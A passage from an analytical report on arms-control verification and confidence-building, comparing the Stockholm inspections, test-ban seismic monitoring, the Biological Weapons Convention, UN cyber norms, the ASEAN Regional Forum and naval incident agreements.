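|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Notice of manoeuvres above 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead | None |
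| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Notice of activities with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, 42 days ahead | Up to three inspections a year; observers at most activities with 17,000 troops or more |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Limits on tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters | After the reductions, inspections each year equal to 15 per cent of its declared units and sites |
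| Vienna Document, 1992 | Notice of activities with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, 42 days ahead | Up to three inspections a year, plus visits to check declared units |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Observation flights; no limits on forces | Up to 42 flights a year over the United States, and 42 over Russia and Belarus together |

Of the five documents in the table, only the two treaties were legally binding. The other three continued to develop alongside the treaties. IFSH's *OSCE-Yearbook 1995/1996* (1997) reprints a later text describing how the Vienna Document of 1990 built on the Stockholm measures and how the 1992 version built on the 1990 one.

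The conventional forces treaty based its inspection quotas on things that could be counted. Each state declared where it kept the weapons the treaty limited, and inspectors compared the declaration with what they found. A state with 200 declared units and sites, for example, had to accept 30 inspections a year once it had made its reductions. A state could refuse an inspection of an undeclared place if it offered some other reassurance, so even this treaty was better at confirming declared weapons than at finding hidden ones.

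### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

The Stockholm conference had been meeting for fourteen months when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Soviet negotiators had long described inspections as a cover for spying. On 29 August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told the conference that his government would accept inspections. The delegates finished the text just over three weeks later, which suggests that Soviet opposition had been the main obstacle.

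The best evidence about the reasons comes from the parallel talks on the INF Treaty. Coe and Vaynman draw on memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings, and find that Soviet political leaders changed their minds about how much harm inspections would do. The leaders concluded that the armed forces were resisting mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass the generals but would have little effect on the balance of power.

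American policy changed too. In the early 1980s Washington demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", but it narrowed the proposal to one production site after realising that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms in its own sensitive factories. As a result, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. The INF evidence bears on Stockholm only indirectly, but the same Soviet leaders agreed to inspections in both cases at around the same time.

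Vaynman offers a more general explanation of why such openings follow a change of leadership. Heavy monitoring is worthwhile when a government has become unsure whether its rival will cheat. A government that is sure its rival will cheat doesn't sign anything, and governments that trust each other don't need intrusive checks.

Suppose a government gains 10 from an agreement if its rival complies, loses 20 if the rival cheats unnoticed, and gets 0 without an agreement. Monitoring lowers its payoff by 2, but exposes cheating early enough to reduce the loss from 20 to 5.

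| Chance that the rival will cheat | Agreement without monitoring | Agreement with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −17 | −5.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 6.5 |

The government prefers a monitored agreement only in the middle row. At 90 per cent it prefers no agreement, and at 10 per cent it prefers one without monitoring. A new leader can move a rival from the top row to the middle one without gaining anyone's trust.

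Vaynman argues that each side's doubts about the other probably made the INF treaty possible, and the record of the talks fits this fairly well. When Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in September 1987 to settle how much verification to demand, they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

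Her account does not rule out that the forum mattered too. Moscow had made some of the necessary concessions before Gorbachev took power. In 1981 Leonid Brezhnev agreed in principle to extend the notification zone to the Urals if the West made a matching concession, and in 1983 the Soviet delegation in Madrid accepted the phrase about adequate verification. Accepting the phrase might have committed Moscow to little, because "adequate" could mean almost anything. But it meant that an official negotiation with inspection on its agenda was already under way when Soviet policy changed.

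However, the Soviet Union changed its position on inspections in several negotiations within about two years. If the Helsinki process had been the main cause, the same shift would have been less likely in bilateral nuclear talks. Separate talks on reducing forces in central Europe, which began in 1973 and included many of the same governments, never reached an agreement. Most likely, the change in Moscow explains why the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at all, and the Stockholm conference explains why they could go to military exercises, on behalf of 35 states, as early as 1987.

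### The experts of 1958 and the treaty of 1963

Scientists had tried to make inspections possible nearly thirty years earlier. In July and August 1958, a Conference of Experts met in Geneva to study how to detect secret nuclear tests. The experts came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side, and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania on the other. Their governments appointed them but gave them no power to agree to a ban.

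The experts succeeded at their own task. Their joint report described a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships that would detect sound waves, seismic waves and radio signals and collect radioactive debris. They also agreed that the network's main weakness was that instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would sometimes have to visit the site.

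The agreement on the science soon came under strain. Data from American underground tests that autumn suggested that the network would confuse more earthquakes with explosions than the experts had thought. In January 1959 the United States asked to revisit the findings, and Soviet officials objected to reopening a settled report. American scientists then pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

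*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why better science couldn't settle the dispute over the ban. The cavity method could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and how much a cheat would lose if caught. Neither side's technical claims could establish how much risk a government should accept.

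By early 1963 the dispute was mainly over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that no seismologist had produced either figure. The figures partly reflected a misunderstanding. Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough, but Kennedy replied that Dean had named a higher number.

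The governments could not judge a quota of inspections separately from the sensors, because whether the difference between three and seven visits mattered depended on how well instruments could narrow the search. In an invented example, seismometers leave 50 suspicious events in a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose among them at random. Three visits would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test and seven would have a 14 per cent chance, so neither offer would deter a determined cheat on its own. If other evidence reduced the list to ten events, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent, and the four extra visits would be valuable.

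The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests, the only category for which inspections had been in dispute, and the treaty contained no inspections. The superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

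The 1958 conference may have helped by giving both governments a shared account of which tests they could detect from outside. But they already knew much of this, since American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949. The idea of a partial ban also predated 1963. Dwight Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and the Soviet Union had rejected it.

Between the two dates, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders, and the public grew more alarmed about radioactive fallout. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July 1963. The case that the conference caused the ban is therefore weak. The conference made a partial treaty easier to define, but governments did not adopt its main proposal, an international network with inspections, for decades.

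### Two decades of seismic experiments

The proposal for a network returned in a different form in 1976, when the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion. Governments from both Cold War blocs and several neutral countries sent seismologists to design a system for exchanging earthquake data that could support a complete test ban. The group's mandate left out the most political question, which was whether the system would be good enough to justify a ban.

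If one station records a seismic wave ten seconds after another, and the wave travels at about eight kilometres a second, the source is roughly 80 kilometres nearer the station that recorded it first. Times from several stations narrow the source down to one area. The method is simple, but it is hard to get dozens of countries to record data in compatible ways, share the results promptly and agree on which signals belong to the same event.

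The group therefore ran the system before any treaty required it. In its first large test, in 1984, national stations mainly exchanged summaries, such as the arrival time and strength of each wave. A second test in 1991 used full recordings, so analysts elsewhere could check a station's readings. A third began in 1995 and sent data continuously to a prototype international centre near Washington.

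Some of the same people later helped build the permanent system. According to a biographical note in Dahlman (*Verification*), the Swedish specialist Ola Dahlman chaired the group from 1982 to 1996, then led the working group on verification at the test-ban treaty's preparatory commission for ten years.

That treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a monitoring system of 337 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The total includes laboratories and sites that were still unfinished long after 1996. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) puts the network at about 300 sensor stations, which detect sound waves and airborne particles from explosions. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

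However, the treaty is not in force, because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The sensors already work because governments agreed to build and run them in advance, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection, whereas one government with doubts was enough under the Stockholm rules. The Group of Scientific Experts therefore contributed to independent verification, but not yet to inspections.

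The group affected the content of the treaty. Daley says that it spent two decades developing and testing concepts that later went into the verification system, and he treats this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. He also calls the group an imperfect model, because its work took so long and relied on existing arms control institutions.

The group's influence on the timing is much harder to find. For most of its life, governments were not negotiating a complete ban, and its technical progress did not lead them to start. Negotiations began in January 1994 because of political changes. The Cold War had ended, the US Congress had halted American tests in 1992, and the Clinton administration had decided in 1993 to seek a full ban. The negotiators produced a treaty in less than three years, but might well have taken longer if they had also had to invent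 and test a monitoring system.

Soviet policy also affected the technical work. In 1986, the year Moscow accepted inspectors at the Stockholm talks, Soviet delegates in Geneva proposed a regular exchange of full seismic recordings, which went further than their earlier position. The change looks like part of the same political decision to reveal more, and is hard to explain as a purely scientific development.

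### What differed between the three cases

| | Helsinki to Stockholm | Conference of Experts | Group of Scientific Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who took part** | 35 governments, including both blocs and neutral states | Scientists from eight countries in the two blocs | Government seismologists from both blocs and neutral states |
| **What outsiders could observe** | Large troop movements, partly by satellite | Tests in the air; underground tests only with doubt | Most underground tests, with more certainty as the network grew |
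| **Technical group** | None; military officers joined the delegations | Yes, for two months | Yes, for twenty years |
| **Review of implementation** | Regular follow-up meetings | None | Reports after each trial |
| **Outside event that changed the bargain** | New leadership in Moscow | Cuban missile crisis and fear of fallout | End of the Cold War and the US halt to testing |
| **Result** | Inspections from 1987 | Partial ban without inspections | Working sensors; inspections not yet available |

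Inspectors arrived first in the one case that had no specialised technical group, probably because their task was easy. An officer visiting a military exercise can count tanks and units without special instruments, and learns little about weapons factories or war plans. Distinguishing a small explosion from an earthquake was much harder, and the negotiators of 1963 could not wait for seismologists to work out how. A technical group therefore seems most useful where governments don't yet know how to observe the activity they want to limit, but it can't make the political decision to allow access.

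The follow-up meetings also deserve some credit, because they brought governments back to discuss how they had carried out the Final Act and so turned complaints about missing information into proposals for stricter rules. The experts of 1958, by contrast, went home after writing their report, and when their findings were disputed a few months later, the argument passed to diplomats who already had positions to defend. But the follow-up meetings' effect is hard to separate from that of the change in Moscow, because three rounds of meetings and conferences took place before Soviet policy shifted.

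Outside events had made these agreements possible and could also undo them. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. The United States withdrew from Open Skies in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. In February 2022, with Russian troops massing at its border, Ukraine used the successor to the Stockholm Document to ask Moscow for an explanation. Russia did not answer, and it invaded less than two weeks later.

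## Which security dialogues never got past talk?

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its 189 members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gives nobody the right to inspect them. It therefore shows fairly directly how much a legal obligation can achieve without verification.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it when it took effect in 1975, but broke it with a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drugs organisation. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Members that suspect a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any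 investigation.

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme. In the 1980s Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons while international inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites. But Iraq at least had to hide its work from inspectors, which the Soviet Union did not have to do.

### Declarations that nobody checks

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed, as a confidence-building measure, to report every year on such things as their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes to the list.

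Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) do not file declarations. Richard Guthrie's *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, or about 60 per cent of the membership. Another 108 had arrived by 12 September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit, which has four staff, collects the declarations but does not check their accuracy.

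Filing declarations also doesn't show that a state is complying. The Soviet Union filed them from 1987 onwards without mentioning its weapons programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had also left a small germ plant out of its declarations. American officials had built it in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, partly to see whether anyone would notice. They said the plant was for defensive work, which the convention allows.

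Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *BWC confidence-building measures* that outsiders cannot read many of the declarations and that few people analyse them. Better forms would not easily solve this. CBW Events points out that shorter forms might attract more members but tell readers less, and longer ones might do the opposite.

### The inspection protocol of 2001

After the Cold War, members tried to add inspections. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts assessed 21 possible verification methods and concluded that none would be enough alone but some combinations could help. A negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, worked on a protocol from 1995 to 2001. Under its draft, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new international organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected breaches.

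In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that changing the text would not help. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the visits would do little to catch cheats but would put companies' trade secrets and American biodefence research at risk.

This is a severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Suppose a country declares 200 sites and inspectors visit ten a year. If the government hides a weapons programme at one of them, inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of visiting that site in a given year. If they would recognise the programme half the time, the chance of detection is 2.5 per cent a year, and it is zero if the government uses a site it never declared. In either case, ten laboratories and companies a year have to let foreigners in.

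Recognising a weapons programme is difficult because the convention bans anything that lacks a peaceful purpose, rather than listing forbidden objects. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this principle the general purpose criterion. For example, the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

However, visits can reveal more than this suggests. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites and left convinced that the work there was offensive, despite their hosts' denials. They had a great advantage over ordinary inspectors because Pasechnik had already told their governments what to look for. In 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed on further visits, but the arrangement broke down before the Western experts reached Russia's military laboratories.

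Supporters of the protocol said that it only had to make cheating riskier, and that American negotiators had themselves asked for some of the limits on visits that weakened it. Both points have some force, but the draft might not have won everyone's agreement even with American support. Some developing countries objected to export controls on biological equipment, which they considered discriminatory, and wanted a committee to oversee cooperation on peaceful biology. Other governments disliked the powers this committee might have.

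The group worked by consensus, so the protocol needed every delegation's agreement. Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) argues that they could have done so under a different rule. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The attack made American officials worry more about terrorists, whom inspectors visiting declared factories would be unlikely to find, and it did not revive the protocol.

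### Another working group

Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group's last scheduled session was set for 7 to 11 December 2026. By the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

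Inspections are further off than that figure suggests. On verification, members mainly expect to agree on another working group, which would start in 2027, but they have not settled what it should discuss. In February the United States wanted it to concentrate on the bans, while others wanted it to cover the whole convention, including the promise to share peaceful technology. Agreement on individual paragraphs is also provisional, and in August several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private.

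The 119 delegations at the Biological Weapons Convention's annual meeting in December 2025 couldn't agree even on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) says that Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years, and that the meeting, planned for three days, ended on the first. The same day, American officials held a side event on a presidential proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the convention, although they hadn't yet worked out many of the details.

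### Eleven norms for cyberspace

Governments have discussed state hacking at the United Nations since 1998. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. These were separate from the promise about commercial cyber theft that the United States and China made that year. Under eight of the norms, states should take some action, such as helping a country under attack or reporting software flaws responsibly. Under the other three, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

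The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and over NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and cost companies around the world billions of dollars. Russia denies responsibility.

These are among the best-documented breaches, but no international body has ruled on them. The evidence comes mainly from security companies and the governments making the accusations. The 2015 report said states should substantiate such accusations but created no procedure for doing so.

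The norm on infrastructure is also less precise than it looks. It covers only activity that violates international law and intentionally damages infrastructure or impairs the services it provides. In February 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had hidden inside the networks of energy and water companies to disrupt them in a future crisis. China rejected the accusation. Even if the accusation is true, adversaries could disagree about whether China broke the norm, because the hackers had not yet disrupted anything.

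Further talks did make some duties clearer. In 2021 a new expert group added an explanation to each norm. On the use of territory, it said a state should take reasonable steps to stop an attack it knows about, but isn't expected to monitor everything on its networks. This is more precise than the 2015 wording, but it also gives a better excuse to a state that ignored an attack.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of expert groups since 2004, followed by two working groups open to all UN members. The second working group ended in July 2025 by agreeing to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, the forum covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with less expertise, and will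 hold a review conference in 2030. These topics do not include verification or how to establish who carried out an attack.

The Mechanism's planning session in March 2026 ended without an agreed agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The Mechanism held its first full session in July. Russian delegates pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian association. Such agreements would not necessarily include checks on compliance.

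After 28 years, the talks have produced a permanent forum, fuller explanations of the norms, and a directory of officials to contact in an emergency. The norms are still voluntary, there are still eleven of them, and governments have not agreed on how to decide whether someone has broken one.

### The ASEAN Regional Forum

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) created its Regional Forum in 1994 to discuss security across Asia and the Pacific. The 27 participants include the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and both Koreas. The founding plan, a concept paper of 1995 that ASEAN has published, set out three stages:

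1. confidence-building measures;
2. preventive diplomacy, which means acting early to stop a dispute from becoming violent;
3. mechanisms for resolving conflicts.

China immediately objected to a third stage in which the forum would resolve conflicts, so ministers called it the "elaboration of approaches to conflicts" instead. For the second stage, preventive diplomacy, the participants agreed in 2001 on a definition that required the consent of every party directly involved in a dispute (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2001). They adopted a work plan in 2011 and another concept paper on how to reach this stage in 2013. Pacific Forum (2019), a research institute in Hawaii, judged that they had still made little progress on either stage.

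The consent requirement explains much of this. Preventive diplomacy is most useful when one side doesn't want outsiders involved, but the rules let that side block it. China, for example, prefers to deal separately with each of its rivals in the South China Sea, and can keep the forum out of those disputes by withholding consent.

The principle of non-interference also excludes conflicts within states. One of the eight guiding principles in ASEAN's *Preventive Diplomacy* limits the practice to conflicts between states, so it does not cover the civil war in Myanmar, although the fighting has driven refugees into neighbouring countries.

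The forum has also had little effect on conflicts that do qualify. In July 2025 Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days along their border. Malaysia's prime minister, who held ASEAN's chair, hosted the ceasefire talks, and Donald Trump threatened to suspend trade negotiations with both countries. The Regional Forum, whose ministers had met in Kuala Lumpur that month, played no visible part.

*The ASEAN Regional Forum and Preventive Diplomacy* (Emmers and Tan, 2016) lists the usual explanations for the forum's failure to reach its second stage, including its large membership, weak institutions and commitment to non-interference. Size alone is not a convincing explanation, since the Helsinki process had more participants, with 35 states.

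### Which explanation fits all three?

| | Biological Weapons Convention | UN talks on cyberspace | ASEAN Regional Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who took part** | Governments, now 189 | Small expert groups, later all UN members | 26 states and the European Union |
| **What outsiders could observe** | Buildings and equipment, but rarely their purpose | Damage after an attack, but not preparations or, with certainty, the attacker | Ships, bases and border fighting |
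| **Technical group** | Yes, in 1992–93, on methods of verification | Expert groups that negotiated texts; none to investigate attacks | Expert meetings, but none on verification |
| **Review of implementation** | Conferences about every five years; nobody checks declarations | Voluntary surveys; first review conference due in 2030 | Annual meetings, without any assessment of each state's conduct |
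| **Outside event** | End of the Cold War opened talks; the anthrax letters did not revive them | Major attacks, including NotPetya, did not produce checks | None that led the main rivals to accept outside involvement |
| **Where it stopped** | Draft inspection protocol | Voluntary norms | Confidence-building |

One possible explanation is that inspectors would have had nothing to count. This explanation fits cyberspace well and biology fairly well, but not the ASEAN Regional Forum. From 2013, anyone with commercial satellite images could watch China build artificial islands in the South China Sea. The forum's members knew what was happening but had no agreed way to respond.

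The fear of losing industrial secrets mattered in the biological talks, but governments overcame it in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. Chemical manufacturers helped negotiators design the inspection procedures. Chemical inspections are easier than biological ones would be, because inspectors can look for listed chemicals and an army needs tonnes of a nerve agent to fight a war, whereas a biological programme can start from a tiny sample and grow what it needs later.

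In cyberspace, the most sensitive secrets belong to governments. A state that showed its hacking tools to foreign inspectors would reveal to its rivals which flaws to repair, so even an honest demonstration could make the tools useless. Industrial secrecy had almost nothing to do with why the ASEAN forum stalled.

All three forums needed consensus, but that alone doesn't explain why they never got past talk. The Helsinki process needed consensus too, and it led to inspections. Governments can also go around a veto. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in the Geneva disarmament conference, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions left a consensus forum in 2007. Wan and colleagues credit their success to agreeing on the goal beforehand, setting a two-year deadline, allowing voting and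 including civil society groups. The resulting treaty relies mainly on states' own reports.

A vote can produce an agreement, but it cannot make a government that voted against inspections open its laboratories. The requirement for consensus probably did the most damage in Geneva after 2001, when it stopped willing governments from testing inspections among themselves within the convention.

Wan and colleagues blame the failed protocol on the major powers' lack of political will. This explanation is correct but limited, and it can be circular if the only evidence for a lack of will is that the talks failed. American policy in the 1990s is a better test. The United States accepted Russian inspectors at its missile bases and international inspectors at its chemical plants, so it had no general objection to inspections. It rejected them for biology because it thought they would reveal too much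 and detect too little.

Political will therefore depends partly on how hard the activity is to observe and how much inspections would reveal. The main rivals in the ASEAN forum, however, could already see much of what they were arguing about, and at least one expected to do better without outside mediators. Better monitoring technology might have changed the outcome of the biological talks but would have done little for the forum.

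### What did the talks achieve?

Defenders of the Biological Weapons Convention point out that biological weapons have not spread as many people feared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention a major share of the credit. It may deserve some, but germs are also slow and unpredictable weapons that can infect the army using them. The number of weapons programmes alone doesn't show how much of the restraint is due to the ban and how much to military judgment.

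The behaviour of accused governments is more direct evidence of a norm. Soviet officials kept up the story about contaminated meat for more than a decade, and sent doctors to the United States in 1988 to defend it. They would hardly have bothered if admitting the truth had done them no harm. The ban had therefore raised *L*, the loss from exposure. But the programme continued, so the loss was too small, or exposure seemed too unlikely, to stop it.

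The cyber norms have at least given governments a shared standard to cite when they complain. In July 2021 the European Union cited them when it urged China not to let hackers operate from its territory. Citing shared norms makes a complaint harder to dismiss as one country's opinion, though China still denied the accusation.

The case for the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) is mainly that rivals keep attending. Pacific Forum says few people dispute that the ARF has built confidence among its members, but that is a favourable judgment, not a measurement. The ARF's own 2013 ARF Concept Paper on Moving Towards Preventive Diplomacy credits its voluntary, consensual rules with making preventive diplomacy acceptable to everyone, but those rules also let any party to a dispute refuse it.

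Security dialogues don't guarantee attendance either. North Korea joined the ASEAN Regional Forum in 2000 and attended regularly for more than twenty years. It stayed away in 2025, when the host was Malaysia, with which it has no diplomatic relations.

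## When has cooperation held without inspections?

Governments don't need inspectors if each can see for itself whether the other is keeping its word. The American and Soviet navies relied on this from 1972, when they agreed on rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other.

### Warships in plain sight

Encounters at sea between American and Soviet forces had become dangerous in the 1960s. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying close to an American aircraft carrier several times, killing its entire crew (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States had proposed talks the month before, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. McKinney (2019), in a review of David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, says Soviet officials apparently feared that their own young officers might rashly start a confrontation between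 the superpowers.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is legally binding but gives neither side a right to inspect. It requires ships to keep clear of each other and forbids them to simulate attacks or shine lights on the other side's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. According to an article by Moss for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet Union also wanted minimum distances but the United States refused, so officers still have to judge what distance is safe.

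Pedrozo says incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, figures he takes from a retired American admiral. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial drop over the first decade. The exact size of the drop is hard to establish. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, another review of Winkler's book, mentions over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including those with the Chinese navy. That is about seven a year up to 2016. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 by 1980. Either incidents kept falling or the two counts are based on different definitions of an incident.

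Nearly all of this evidence is American. McKinney points out that Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American participant but used hardly any Russian sources, so we don't know whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were just as much at fault.

The rules could work without inspectors because the victim of a breach was always there to see it. A crew facing a mock attack has its own radar records and, these days, video. The chance that the other side would see a breach was close to 1, so *p* in the model *p* × *L* ≥ *g* depended almost entirely on whether the navies would agree that an act broke the rules. They settled such questions by passing complaints through naval attachés and holding a review every year.

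*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the review went ahead in 1980 despite tensions between the two countries. In April, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of repeated harassment of the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress, and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach. The US delegation went, but turned down the lavish entertainment outside the capital.

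The complaints had results, at least according to the Americans. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when one type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, his officers raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that both navies still behaved correctly, with small exceptions, when relations were poor again by the early 1980s, so the thaw around 1972 probably doesn't fully explain their restraint. The navies also gave up little by following the rules. A close pass might produce a better photograph or annoy a rival captain, but the other navy could do the same the next day, and both wanted to sail freely around the world.

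The agreement worked less well when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships sailing close to Crimea to assert a right of passage. The agreement covered only the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about the law nearer the coast. In April 2016 Russian jets repeatedly flew low over the USS *Donald Cook*. American officers objected at the annual review that June, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016), but Moss lists further unsafe flights in 2017. These breaches were visible to everyone, probably intentionally.

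### The same talks with China

The United States and China have held maritime safety talks since 1998 and in 2014 agreed on non-binding rules for encounters. Global Times (2026) reports that the two militaries held their latest annual meeting in Shanghai in November 2026 and reviewed how they had carried out the rules over the previous year. The report includes no incident figures.

Regular meetings haven't made encounters reliably safe. In 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky intercepts by Chinese aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. China cancelled the 2022 talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in 2024.

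Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who advised on investigations under the 1998 arrangement, gives two reasons why a copy of the Soviet agreement would not work with China. Rules for navies don't bind civilian vessels, and in 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable an American surveillance ship was towing. The governments also disagree about whether such surveillance is lawful in the waters where China claims economic rights. Pedrozo isn't neutral, since he opposed an agreement partly because it would raise the Chinese navy's status, but the legal dispute is real.

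Breaches are as easy to see in encounters between the US and Chinese militaries as they were in the Cold War, but the two sides' aims are different. China wants American surveillance near its coast to end, so a frightening intercept may serve its purpose. Both militaries at least witness the incidents they discuss, whereas in the US–China AI incident channel each government would depend on the other to report its own accidents.

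### Pledges in front of other leaders

Outsiders have a much harder time seeing how well a government guards the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that terrorists could use in a bomb. The Nuclear Security Summits tried to improve security through public promises. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, and many announced pledges of their own choosing.

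At the first Nuclear Security Summit, 29 countries made more than 50 specific pledges. They had completed about 60 per cent of them a year later, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and about 80 per cent by February 2012, according to the Arms Control Association (2012). The Arms Control Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* counts more than 935 actions by 53 states over all four summits.

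These figures reflect how achievable the pledges were more than how much the summits changed. States wrote their own pledges and reported their own progress, and the researchers who compiled the 80 per cent figure had only public documents to work from. Some pledges were to hold conferences or open training centres. Cann (2012) notes in *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* that one completed pledge, Britain's ratification of a UN convention on nuclear terrorism, dated from September 2009, seven months before the summit.

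The removals of highly enriched uranium are better evidence, because the recipient can weigh the material. Ukraine pledged in 2010 to give up its stock. The Irish Times' *Nuclear security system still little more than theory* describes how it did so in three shipments to Russia under an American programme, finishing in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. The United States had promised Ukraine a new research facility in return, so the summit alone didn't persuade it.

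Other removals are weaker evidence. The Arms Control Association lists the removal of all highly enriched uranium from Chile among the completed pledges, but that material left the country in March 2010, a month before the first summit. The Center also credits Serbia, which gave up its uranium later that year but had not attended the summit. American programmes to retrieve reactor fuel were already well under way and would probably have collected some of this material without the summits.

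Cann thinks the summits' momentum helped many states keep their pledges. This is plausible, since a president who will face the same leaders in two years has a reason to press a slow ministry to act. The rise from 60 to 80 per cent before Seoul fits that account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that projects take time.

The summits left the most sensitive material almost untouched. Most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military stocks, but the pledges mainly concerned civilian material. *2014 Nuclear Security Summit Must Focus On Building an International Nuclear Security* (2013), from the U.S.-Korea Institute at SAIS, announced a progress report that described the largely national efforts as inadequate and called for a common system.

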